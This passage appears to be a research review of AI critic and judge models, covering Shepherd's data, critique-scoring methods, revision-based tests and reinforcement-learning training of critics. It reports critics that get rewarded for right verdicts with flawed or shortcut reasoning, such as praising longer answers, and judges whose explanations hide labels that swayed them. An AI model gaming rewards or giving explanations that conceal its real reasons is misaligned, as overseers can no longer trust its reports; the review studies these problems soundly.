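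*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about quality. The study used GPT-4 to split critiques into single points and check each one. GPT-4 accepted 83% of the points in Shepherd's human-written critiques, compared with 70% for critiques by the 13-billion-parameter SelFee. The human critiques also covered 61% of the points in GPT-4's reference critiques, compared with 51% for SelFee's. They were short, averaging 3.3 points each, while critiques by a mix of language models averaged 8.1. However, the annotators had seen the correct answer, which probably helped them, and the study did not check any of the forum data.

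Someone outside Meta later fine-tuned StableBeluga-13B, an open chat model, on Shepherd's data and published the result as Shepherd-13b. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score the model's critiques from 1 to 7. It averaged 3.23, below the 5.41 for SelFee-13B and the 5.03 for LLaMA2-13B-Chat, which had no special training as a critic.

The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes a typical problem. A shop has 100 customers on the first day, 50 more on the second than on the first, and 500 over three days. The answer under review gives 150 for the first day and 350 for the third, instead of 100 and 250. Shepherd-13b's critique is that the answer "misses a step" and doesn't count the third day's customers. The critique omits the error in the first day's figure and the correct total for the third.

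This is weak evidence against Meta's full dataset, because the public repository describes only the human critiques. If Shepherd-13b was trained on those alone, it had about a sixth of the original examples and none from forums. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 can overrate SelFee's style, though that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than two points. But the result suggests that 1,300 careful critiques aren't enough to train a good critic without the right training recipe.

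### What a critic learns from this data

Votes measure how many readers found a critique convincing. Suppose 80% of replies that call an answer wrong are themselves right, and a filter keeps only the replies that outscore the answer. If 30% of the right replies and 10% of the mistaken ones do so, the filter keeps 24 right and 2 mistaken replies out of every 100, which raises accuracy from 80% to 92%. If mistaken replies sound confident and 25% of them outscore the answer, accuracy rises only to 83%. Voting therefore works best where readers can check a claim, for example by running code. It is less reliable in history or medicine, where most readers have to trust whoever sounds knowledgeable.

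In another weak example from the paper's own training data, the critique calls an answer wrong without showing that it was wrong when written. Someone had asked when Internet Explorer would support rounded corners, and the answer was that version 8 wouldn't and that Microsoft had announced nothing further. The critique begins "You are obviously wrong", gives useful news about plans for version 9 and ends by asking someone to "kill IE".

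Wang, Yu and colleagues found the forum data more varied and informative than the paid critiques, but also less formal. Shepherd reproduced some patterns from the forum data. When asked to criticise a list of papers by authors who share a name, it wrote "I'm not sure if the answers to my questions are right", as if it had asked the question. On forums, the person who replies to an answer is often the one who asked the question. A developer could reduce this problem by having a model rewrite the critiques in a neutral voice, as long as someone checks that their content stays the same.

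A critic trained mainly on faulty answers may also tend to report faults in correct ones. The paid examples were critiques of answers chosen because they were likely to be wrong, and the published breakdown of error types contains no "no error" cases. The forum data did include critiques of mostly right answers, but the paper doesn't give a count.

In one test, Shepherd reviewed an answer that said frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Shepherd called this inaccurate, claimed that some frogs eat mainly plants, and offered a "more accurate" answer that repeated its critique almost word for word. Human raters found that Shepherd misjudged whether an answer was correct more often than ChatGPT did, although it also wrote more critiques that earned the top score.

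The ratings don't separate false alarms from missed errors, so we can't confirm from them that the training data caused this. But false alarms matter a lot when most answers are right. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and a critic catches 8 of them but also objects to a fifth of the correct ones. It will raise 18 false alarms while catching 8 real errors. The obvious precaution is to include many correct answers in the training data, with critiques that confirm they are correct and suggest a change only where one would help.

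### What Meta released

Shepherd started from an open model, but Meta didn't release Shepherd's own weights, according to Cui, Yuan and colleagues. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the project's repository page from March 2024. The page lists the raw annotations from RWS Moravia, the processed training data and the script that converts the annotations into training data. It doesn't mention the forum threads or a training program. The data licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, allows people to share and adapt the data with credit, but not for commercial purposes. Meta had last updated the repository on 10 August 2023, two days after the paper came out.

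A developer who wants to rebuild Shepherd therefore has to collect and filter the forum threads again, and small differences in the filters could produce a different dataset. SelFee is easier to reproduce because Ye, Jo and colleagues released its code, its training examples and the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which anyone with LLaMA can use to reconstruct the model. They restrict their online demo to non-commercial use and note that OpenAI's terms apply to the text ChatGPT generated. A company would therefore need to check the licences before building a product on either dataset.

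## Measuring whether a critique is good

Critiques usually have no answer key, and two good critiques of the same answer may not share a sentence. Researchers have rated critiques as a whole, checked their claims one at a time, and tested whether the critiques lead to better answers. A bad critique can score well on any of these methods.

### How Meta tested Shepherd

Wang, Yu and colleagues compared Shepherd's critiques with those of Alpaca 7B, SelFee 7B and ChatGPT on 352 answers. Fifty came from each of AlpacaFarm, FairEval, CosmosQA, OBQA (school science), PIQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The other 52 were answers to the Reddit questions in CritiqueEval, which were posted between June 2022 and June 2023, after the training data of both Shepherd and ChatGPT ended.

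GPT-4 and human raters scored each critique on this scale:

| Score | Verdict on the answer | Rest of the critique |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Right | Names the most important errors and says how to fix them, or gives very useful suggestions for a correct answer |
| 6 | Right | Names the most important errors, or gives useful suggestions |
| 5 | Right | Misses the important errors, or gives less useful suggestions |
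| 4 | Right | Nothing more |
| 3 | Vague | Or the critique answers the question itself |
| 2 | Wrong | |
| 1 | None | Random text, or a repeat of the answer |

In a separate pairwise test, the raters saw two critiques of the same answer and chose the one that pointed out key errors or made constructive suggestions. They could also say that neither was significantly better. Ties seem to have counted as half a win, since some of the published rates on 50 questions include half a question. These are Shepherd's win rates:

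| Opponent | GPT-4, all data | People, all data | People, AlpacaFarm | People, FairEval | People, CritiqueEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% | 67% | 76% | 86.5% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% | 55% | 59% | 68.3% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% | 38% | 59% | 66.3% |

The 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

which is 5.2 points for all 352 answers and 13.9 points for a set of 50. Shepherd's lead over Alpaca is far outside the margin with either kind of rater. (The human figure of 72.4% is probably a misprint, because the seven datasets average 75.1%, but this makes no difference to the conclusion.) People also clearly preferred Shepherd to SelFee, while GPT-4 couldn't separate them. GPT-4's preference for Shepherd over ChatGPT is barely outside the margin, and people had no preference. The human results deserve more weight here, since GPT-4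 had also chosen which checkpoint of Shepherd to test.

People's preference for Shepherd is outside the margin on all seven datasets against Alpaca, and on two, TruthfulQA and CritiqueEval, against SelFee. People preferred ChatGPT to Shepherd on AlpacaFarm's questions and Shepherd to ChatGPT on FairEval's, but both results are within 14 points of an even split. Shepherd's 66.3% against ChatGPT on CritiqueEval is outside the margin, but not after correcting for the number of datasets tested. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the CritiqueEval result as evidence that Shepherd generalises to new questions. The questions were new, but the kind of text was familiar because Shepherd had trained largely on forum replies, some of them from Reddit.

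### Why GPT-4's direct scores misled

The average scores on the 1-to-7 scale look quite different from the win rates:

| Critic | GPT-4 | People, printed average | People, recalculated from the seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.91 | 2.82 |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.84 | 3.60 |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.59 | 4.31 |

Human raters found that most of Alpaca's critiques had the wrong verdict, but GPT-4 gave them a score of 4.69, which would mean that Alpaca usually judged answers correctly. Alpaca praised nearly everything, including an answer that recommended the stock market and real estate as investments "with no risk at all". GPT-4 also scored SelFee above Shepherd, although people clearly preferred Shepherd. SelFee often made general suggestions, such as adding examples to an answer that already had plenty, and GPT-4 rewarded these suggestions but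 people didn't.

GPT-4's scores also conflict with its pairwise preferences. It scored ChatGPT almost a point above Shepherd but preferred Shepherd in 56% of pairs. The instructions may explain part of this. The scoring scale puts the verdict first, while the pairwise prompt mentions only errors and suggestions, which helps a critic that finds fault freely.

Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison when GPT-4 is the rater. That seems sensible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format. GPT-4 scored each critique by itself, while people saw all the critiques of an answer together, so the gap between GPT-4's scores and the human scores could come from the rater or from the presentation. They also say that GPT-4's scores were too close together to separate good critics from bad, but this is hard to see in the data, where GPT-4's averages span 1.56 points and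 the recalculated human averages span 1.73.

GPT-4 misread one critique of an answer to a math problem. In the problem, a team played 22 games and won eight more than it lost. The team therefore won 15, but the answer under review was 22. The critique called 22 correct and then calculated a total of 14. GPT-4, which had the right answer in its prompt, gave the critique a 5 for having "clearly" confirmed that the answer was wrong.

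The human score table is also inconsistent. It gives ChatGPT an average of 4.59 across seven datasets, but ChatGPT's highest score on any of them is 4.56. Recalculating the averages from the dataset scores puts Shepherd ahead of ChatGPT instead of behind. The caption describes ChatGPT as generally better on the public datasets, yet Shepherd scores higher on five of those six. Either the averages or the dataset scores are wrong, and the published figures don't show which. The safest reading is that the two critics were about level, as in the human pairwise test.

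An average also doesn't show how differently ChatGPT and Shepherd behaved. Most of ChatGPT's critiques scored 4 because they had the right verdict and little else, while Shepherd's more often scored either 7 or 2. A critic that scores 7 half the time and 2 the other half averages 4.5, which beats a critic that always scores 4, even though the first is wrong about half the answers. An expert who can recognise and ignore the bad critiques might still prefer the first critic, but a program that discards every answer the critic rejects would do much better with the second.

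### When the rater has to know the chemistry

Human ratings are limited by what the raters know. Wang, Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an answer about why elderly people have a strong body odour. According to the answer, skin loses its antioxidant protection with age, so more of its fats oxidise and produce a compound called nonenal. The critique is favourable about the explanation but calls for changing "nonenal" to "nonanal".

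Nonenal and nonanal are different compounds, since nonenal has a carbon-carbon double bond that nonanal lacks. A rater who doesn't know the subject could easily mistake the critique for a spelling correction and give it a high score. A rater who looks up the compounds will find one study that linked the smell to 2-nonenal, which supports the original answer. Another study found no 2-nonenal in older people but found raised levels of nonanal, which partly supports the critique. A good critique would have mentioned that the evidence is divided.

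No score on the 1-to-7 scale suits this critique. Its overall verdict that the answer is broadly right is defensible, so it should get at least a 4. But anyone who followed its advice would replace one disputed claim with another and believe they had fixed a mistake.

### Checking a critique claim by claim

Sun and colleagues replaced the single score with a set of smaller decisions. Their method, MetaCritique, has three steps:

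1. GPT-4 answers the question and writes its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. GPT-4 splits the reference critique and the critique being tested into claims that each make one point.
3. GPT-4 marks each claim in the tested critique as true or false, and checks whether that critique covers each claim in the reference critique.

The scores are

precision = true claims / all claims in the critique

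recall = reference claims covered / all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 300 critiques of 100 answers from Shepherd's human-annotated data. Two postgraduate students labelled the same claims as GPT-4, and a third checked their work. GPT-4 matched these labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another student did. Its F1 scores correlated with the human ones at 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.89 for critiques written by models. When GPT-4 simply scored each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.39. Checking claims with two weaker, open WizardLM models still gave higher correlations than that, at 0.73 and 0.71.

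The comparison favours MetaCritique, however, because the students worked from GPT-4's references and list of claims, and the human F1 uses the same formula. The high correlation shows that GPT-4 labels claims much as people do, but not that F1 measures what makes a critique good. In a separate experiment more relevant to that question, GPT-4 revised answers using each of two rival critiques, and both GPT-4 and people tended to judge the revision based on the higher-F1 critique as better.

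These are the average scores GPT-4 gave several critics. F1 is averaged over individual critiques, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B (open) | 76.4% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| UltraCM 13B (open) | 73.6% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| Shepherd's human annotators | 83.2% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| SelFee 13B (open) | 69.6% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

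The human critiques have the highest precision, but their low recall puts them fourth on F1. They contain fewer than half as many claims as GPT-4's reference critiques. Meta had told the annotators that they could skip minor issues, so following the instructions lowered their recall. Finding an error that GPT-4 missed doesn't raise recall either. Sun and colleagues accept that recall is unsuitable for creative work, where many different suggestions could be equally good.

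Every claim counts equally, which can hide a serious mistake. In one example, the question is who "is an injured athlete in bed", given that this makes Kevin more physically versatile than Nick. The answer under review picks Kevin, which is wrong. A critique by Vicuna 33B calls the answer correct and asks for a clearer justification. It also notes that Nick is the injured one and that Kevin can perform various activities, both of which are true. GPT-4 marks five of its seven claims as true and finds that it covers two of the five reference claims:

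F1 = 2 × (5/7) × (2/5) / (5/7 + 2/5) = 20/39 = 0.51

(The paper prints 10/39.) This score is close to SelFee's average, and the critique would have scored 2 on Meta's scale. The simplest fix is to check the verdict separately and report precision and recall only for critiques with the correct verdict.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, since raters only have to read what the critic wrote. *Counsel* (2026) is a set of human ratings of critiques of AI agents' work, and its annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. The set can show whether a critic's objections are sound but is much less useful for measuring the errors it overlooks, so a critic that objects only to the most obvious mistakes would look excellent.

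### Checking the revised answer

When questions have a known answer, an evaluator can judge a critique by what it leads to instead of grading the critique itself. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote *RealCritic* in response to an earlier test, CriticBench, which accepts a critique if it correctly calls a solution right or wrong. CriticBench would therefore accept a critique that rejects the wrong leap-year answer because "the Moon causes it".

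Graduate students read critiques of maths solutions and found that 81.3% had the right verdict. But 26.0% of all the critiques had the right verdict and a poor analysis, so about a third of those that CriticBench would have accepted were bad. The students' ratings of critiques with the wrong verdict are less useful, because their instructions counted such a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted its verdict. A critique that consistently approved a wrong solution was therefore rated as high quality.

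In RealCritic, a model reads a question and a supplied solution, criticises the solution step by step until it finds an error, and then writes a corrected one. The model's score is the share of its final answers that are right. The 2,093 questions come from five maths sets and three multiple-choice sets. About half of the supplied solutions are correct, so a model that changed none of them would score about 50%.

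| Model | Solves the question unaided | Criticises and corrects its own solution | Criticises and corrects another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

All six models scored above 50% when correcting other models' solutions, half of which were already right, but four of the six got more questions right by solving them unaided (first column). Beating 50% is therefore weak evidence that a model's critiques are useful. With those four models, a developer would do better to discard the solution and have the model answer the question from scratch.

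Part of the problem is that the models turned correct solutions into wrong ones. When Tang and colleagues gave three of the models only wrong solutions, the models corrected 38% to 42% of them. If they corrected wrong solutions at the same rate in the main test, where half the solutions were wrong, they must have turned between 20% and 30% of the correct solutions into wrong ones.

o1-mini was the only model that improved by criticising its own work, but its unaided score may be too low. It got 20.1% on the college maths set, where the other five got 40% to 46%, despite being among the best on harder Olympiad problems. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't read some of its first answers, in which case the later gain had little to do with criticism.

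The same model writes the critique and the correction, so if it knows the answer, it can write a useless critique and still produce a correct solution. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by fixing the order of the steps. In a manual check of 100 outputs, 98% followed the instructions, but following the order doesn't show that the correction depended on the critique.

### Separating the critic from the reviser

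A fairer measure compares two revisions of the same answer:

critique gain = accuracy after revision with the critique − accuracy after revision without it

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, used this baseline. They gave the jobs of answering, criticising and revising to separate models, and changed the size of one at a time, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family. The table shows the effect on four of their five tasks, in percentage points:

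| Task | Average gain from the 0.6B critic | Best minus worst critic size | Best minus worst reviser size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 10.3 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 7.9 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up code | 11.1 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| News summaries | 5.2 | 8.0 | 23.4 |

Even the smallest critic helped, and the size of the reviser mattered far more than the size of the critic. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse on average than the originals. Yang, Harris and colleagues examined 50 answers that the 0.6B reviser had made worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser had changed parts of the answer that were already right. In the other nine, the critique contained bad advice, which the 0.6B reviser followed and the 32B reviser ignored.

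A critique's score therefore depends heavily on the reviser. A sound critique can look harmful if the reviser is weak, while a strong reviser can make a bad critique look harmless. On a question as easy as the one about leap years, a strong reviser would probably correct the answer without a critique, so even a perfect critique would have a gain of zero.

The gain may also come from receiving some feedback, whatever its content. In *iFlip* (2026), models repeatedly edited a text to change how a classifier labelled it, with random feedback as a control. Random feedback beat no feedback in three of four tests, raising the success rate from 51% to 67% in one of them. Yang, Harris and colleagues had no such control, so part of their gain could have the same cause.

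Good critiques can be hard to distinguish from much simpler feedback by their effect on revisions. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model revised answers to 50 queries using either experts' written critiques or only their votes. Both sets of revisions scored higher than the originals, with no significant difference between them. The critique-based revision was best for 22 queries, the vote-based revision for 10, and the original answer for 18. The vote-based revisions were sometimes better because the model cut irrelevant material more freely, such as a digression about corporate vision that the critique-based revision mostly kept.

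A developer who wants to test a critic this way needs several comparisons:

- Use correct and incorrect answers in the proportions expected in practice, and count repaired and spoiled answers separately.
- Have the same reviser work with the critique, with no critique, and with a critique taken from a different question. The last of these controls for the effect of any feedback.
- Use the reviser that will do the job in practice, and repeat the test with a weaker and a stronger one.
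- Collect enough questions. If the critique changes whether the revision is right on a fifth of 200 questions, the margin of error on the gain is about 6 points.

On open-ended tasks, evaluators can't count right answers, so they need another judge, which has the usual biases. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) has a model score the critique on qualities such as specificity and coverage, and separately score how well the revision carries out its advice. The second score helps show whether a critique was clear enough to act on, but not whether its advice was good, because a reviser can follow bad advice perfectly.

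### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

A judge's explanation can be accurate and useful without showing why the judge preferred an answer, which is often what developers read it to find out. A judge might reject the wrong leap-year answer because it is short, then correctly explain that the Earth's spin isn't the reason for leap years. The explanation would help someone fix the answer, but it would hide the judge's bias against short answers.

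*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that compare recorded speech, separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons, and whether those reasons mention the feature of the input that changed the verdict. Most earlier studies tested only the first.

A judge can make its critique match its verdict by deciding first and then writing reasons to fit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that wrote their critique before the verdict with judges that wrote it afterwards. In seven of eight settings, the critique matched the verdict better when it was written afterwards. Text written after a verdict can't have influenced it, so a close match is poor evidence that the critique explains the decision.

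To test the second property, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added false labels to pairs of answers. In one test, a label said that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. They measured how far this shifted the judge's choices towards the "new" answer, and how often its explanation mentioned the date. Each figure is based on 100 pairs:

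| Judge | Factual answers: shift, in points | Explanations that mention the date | Stories: shift, in points | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B (open) | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B (open) | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |

The most extreme case was Claude 3 Haiku, whose choices between stories shifted by 71 points though its explanations never mentioned the date. A judge might reasonably distrust a factual answer because it dates from 1950, but its explanation should then say so. The date is harder to defend as a reason to prefer one story to another.

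Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it mattered, either. When the labels gave the writers' ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. The explanations were therefore an unreliable guide to whether a label had affected the verdict. The prompt asked for the verdict and then a brief reason, so longer reasoning before the verdict might have revealed more. For now, a developer who suspects a bias should change the suspected feature and check whether the verdict changes, as in the tests for answer order and length.

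Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for changes in the explanation when the verdict stayed the same. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two paraphrases of one summary, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program. The explanations with and without labels differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even where the verdict was unchanged. That figure is difficult to believe. The formula is

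distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

so a distance of 0.78 means a similarity of −0.56, as if the two explanations had nearly opposite meanings. Perhaps the published number is the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Some change in wording is also to be expected when the prompt contains new labels.

Their proposed remedy has better support. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores decide the verdict. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges with an ordinary prompt changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked notes. Asking the judge to consider the same criteria without locking its notes made almost no difference (76% to 82%), which suggests that the improvement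 came from the locking.

Before seeing any labels, judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal. That is the right verdict for two paraphrases of the same summary, but the same caution could make judges miss real differences in quality between other summaries.

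## Training critics after Shepherd

Shepherd learned by imitating critiques that people had written. Imitation teaches a model what a critique looks like, but doesn't test whether the critique helps anyone improve an answer. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained critics with reinforcement learning, which rewards critiques for results such as a corrected answer or a correct verdict. A critic can learn to get some of these rewards without writing good critiques, and much of the research in 2026 has been on preventing this.

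### Rewarding critiques that repair programs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL to comment on computer programs. They judged each critique by whether the revised program passed unit tests, which automatically run a program on set inputs and check its output. RealCritic also judges critiques by the revised answers, but CTRL uses the results for training. The critic and the model that writes the programs both start from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and training changes only the critic.

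In the first stage, the critic learns from the results of running code:

1. The programming model writes a solution, and the training system runs it against the tests.
2. A template turns the result into a hint. If every test passes, the hint recommends brief praise, and if every test fails, it recommends a fresh start. In between, it gives an input with the expected and actual outputs. If the program crashes, it gives the error.
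3. The model reads the hint and writes a critique without mentioning it. The critique has an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
4. The critic trains on these critiques with the hints removed, so it has to learn to find faults from the problem and the code alone.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 18,820 programming problems. The critic writes eight critiques of a program, and the programming model makes one revision from each. A critique earns a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. A method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares the eight rewards:

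advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight revisions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two critiques that led to passing revisions get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training makes critiques like those two more likely. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

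These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set:

| Critic | Programs that pass after revision | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Untrained Qwen, shown the test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
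| CTRL, five rounds | 16.2 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

The first stage didn't raise the pass rate above the untrained critic's, because the critic's advice made 38% of the correct programs incorrect. Reinforcement learning cut this to 11%. The trained critic then did as well without test results as the untrained one did with them. Five rounds of criticism from the trained critic doubled the original pass rate. Five rounds with the untrained critic reached only 9.2%, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gain.

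The gains were smaller on easier problems. Five rounds raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on the basic exercises in MBPP+. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, CTRL raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's pass rate rose higher with the untrained Qwen critic (35.5%) than with CTRL (34.1%).

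A critique can also earn the full reward with a faulty diagnosis. In one of the paper's examples, a program has to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. It adds the counts for the two conditions, so it double-counts any substring that meets both. CTRL's critique mentions the overlap, but it also wrongly claims that the program skips some substrings, and recommends checking every substring with nested loops. Following that advice would produce a correct but slower program. Such advice may be one reason 16.6% of programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time after CTRL's critiques, compared with 10.5% before.

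Developers can use CTRL without tests, but training it takes thousands of problems that have them. Unit tests can't check writing such as a letter of condolence, so for tasks like this researchers usually reward a critic for picking the answer that people preferred.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

A *generative reward model* writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. If training rewards only the choice, a model that writes a worthless critique and chooses at random is still rewarded half the time. Suppose a model judges 50 of 100 pairs correctly on their merits and chooses at random for the rest. It will make about 75 correct choices, and about 25 of those rewards will go to critiques unrelated to the quality of the answers.

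Luck should mostly average out over a long training run, because a bad critique will be penalized as often as it is rewarded. Shortcuts are more harmful because training strengthens them. AlpacaFarm's human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time, so a model that always praises the longer answer as "comprehensive" would get more reward than one that guesses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, estimated how often models reach the right verdict but give a flawed critique. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with the human one in HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes people's written reasons for their preferences. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. These rates may be too high, because a critique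 that makes a good point the human rater missed can count as flawed. On maths problems, where guessing seldom works, right answers rarely came from invalid reasoning.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its model lists criteria, picks a winner on each and then picks an overall winner. Rewarding only the overall choice raised the model's accuracy on that choice from 72.8% to 74.9% on HelpSteer3, but its accuracy on the separate criteria, which are its stated reasons, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

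Rewarding correct verdicts can still be useful. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B both to answer maths questions and to write critiques judging whether sampled answers were right. They kept one right and one wrong answer per question, so a model that called everything wrong would gain nothing. After training on both tasks, the model's average maths accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 56.7% after training on answering alone. Its verdicts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% after training on critiques alone. Training on critiques alone also raised maths accuracy, from 41.6% to 48.3%. Yang, Wang and colleagues still describe the verdict reward as noisy, because it doesn't check the critique's reasoning.

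### Rewarding the critique as well

Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for making the same main points as a person. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and measures their overlap with F1, the combination of precision and recall that MetaCritique also uses. The reward is

- −1 if the output is unreadable,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less,
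- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ sets the size of the bonus.

The grader is much more accurate when it has the human critique. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique. The sample is small, but a gap of 37 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

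Most preference pairs have no human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus from the pairs that do, then predicts it for the rest. This second model keeps learning throughout training because the critiques change as the reward model improves. A frozen version gradually became less accurate. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

With 164,000 training pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% on seven test sets, compared with 61.6% when training rewarded only the verdict. (The paper lists 64.8% overall, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The improved rewards also helped when training another model to write answers. Across four judges, that model's answers beat those of a model trained with the verdict-only version 52% of the time and lost 39%.

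Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace the single bonus with a checklist. One model learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second model marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Leaving out the misstated point would have raised the score to 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. Only critiques with the right verdict receive this extra reward, as in the January method.

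The checklist also helps when every sampled critique of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, which would normally leave the model nothing to learn from. The model then gets the checklist and the faults in one of its critiques, but not the right verdict, and writes a new critique. If that critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the old one in training.

Another 48,000 training pairs have only preference labels. On these, the checklist writer earns a reward when its checklists give higher scores to critiques with the right verdict than to those with the wrong one. The table shows average accuracy on seven test sets:

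| Training method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict reward only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reward plus the January bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The January bonus made almost no difference in this comparison. EnGRICH did better, but human critiques alone didn't produce the gain. When Gemma received critique rewards and guided retries only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, it averaged 67.4%, the same as with verdict rewards alone. When the checklist writer's training stopped after the human critiques, Gemma averaged 66.7%. The human critiques were therefore useful mainly as a starting point for checklists on other pairs.

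The effect on the critiques was larger. The share of Gemma's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 that came with a flawed critique was 25.8% without the checklist score and 17.1% with it. GPT-5.5 made these comparisons, and the percentages depend heavily on how it matches points. On another measure of agreement with human critiques, EnGRICH scored only 19%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues' method, STEP-GRM, supervises the model's verdict on each criterion separately. They train a 4-billion-parameter probe to pick the better answer on one criterion, or to call a tie. The probe isn't given the other criteria or the overall verdict, so it can't copy the model's final choice. The model gets one reward for the right overall verdict and another for the share of its criterion verdicts that match the probe's. If it picks answer A on all four criteria and the probe agrees on two, it gets half of the second reward,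 even if A is the better answer overall. During training, reference criteria written by a much larger Qwen model also guide the model's choice of criteria.

STEP-GRM's accuracy on separate criteria was 65.8%, compared with 54.3% with the verdict reward alone. Its overall accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 76.7%, compared with 74.9%, and its average on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another test of reward models, was 1.4 points higher. A Qwen model also computed the criterion scores, so part of the 11.5-point gain on separate criteria may come from tendencies it shares with the model that wrote the training labels.

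All three methods improve the critiques more than the verdicts, which gain only one to three points. The extra training may not be worthwhile for a developer who uses only the verdicts, but it could matter a good deal if people will read the critiques.

### Open models trained as general judges

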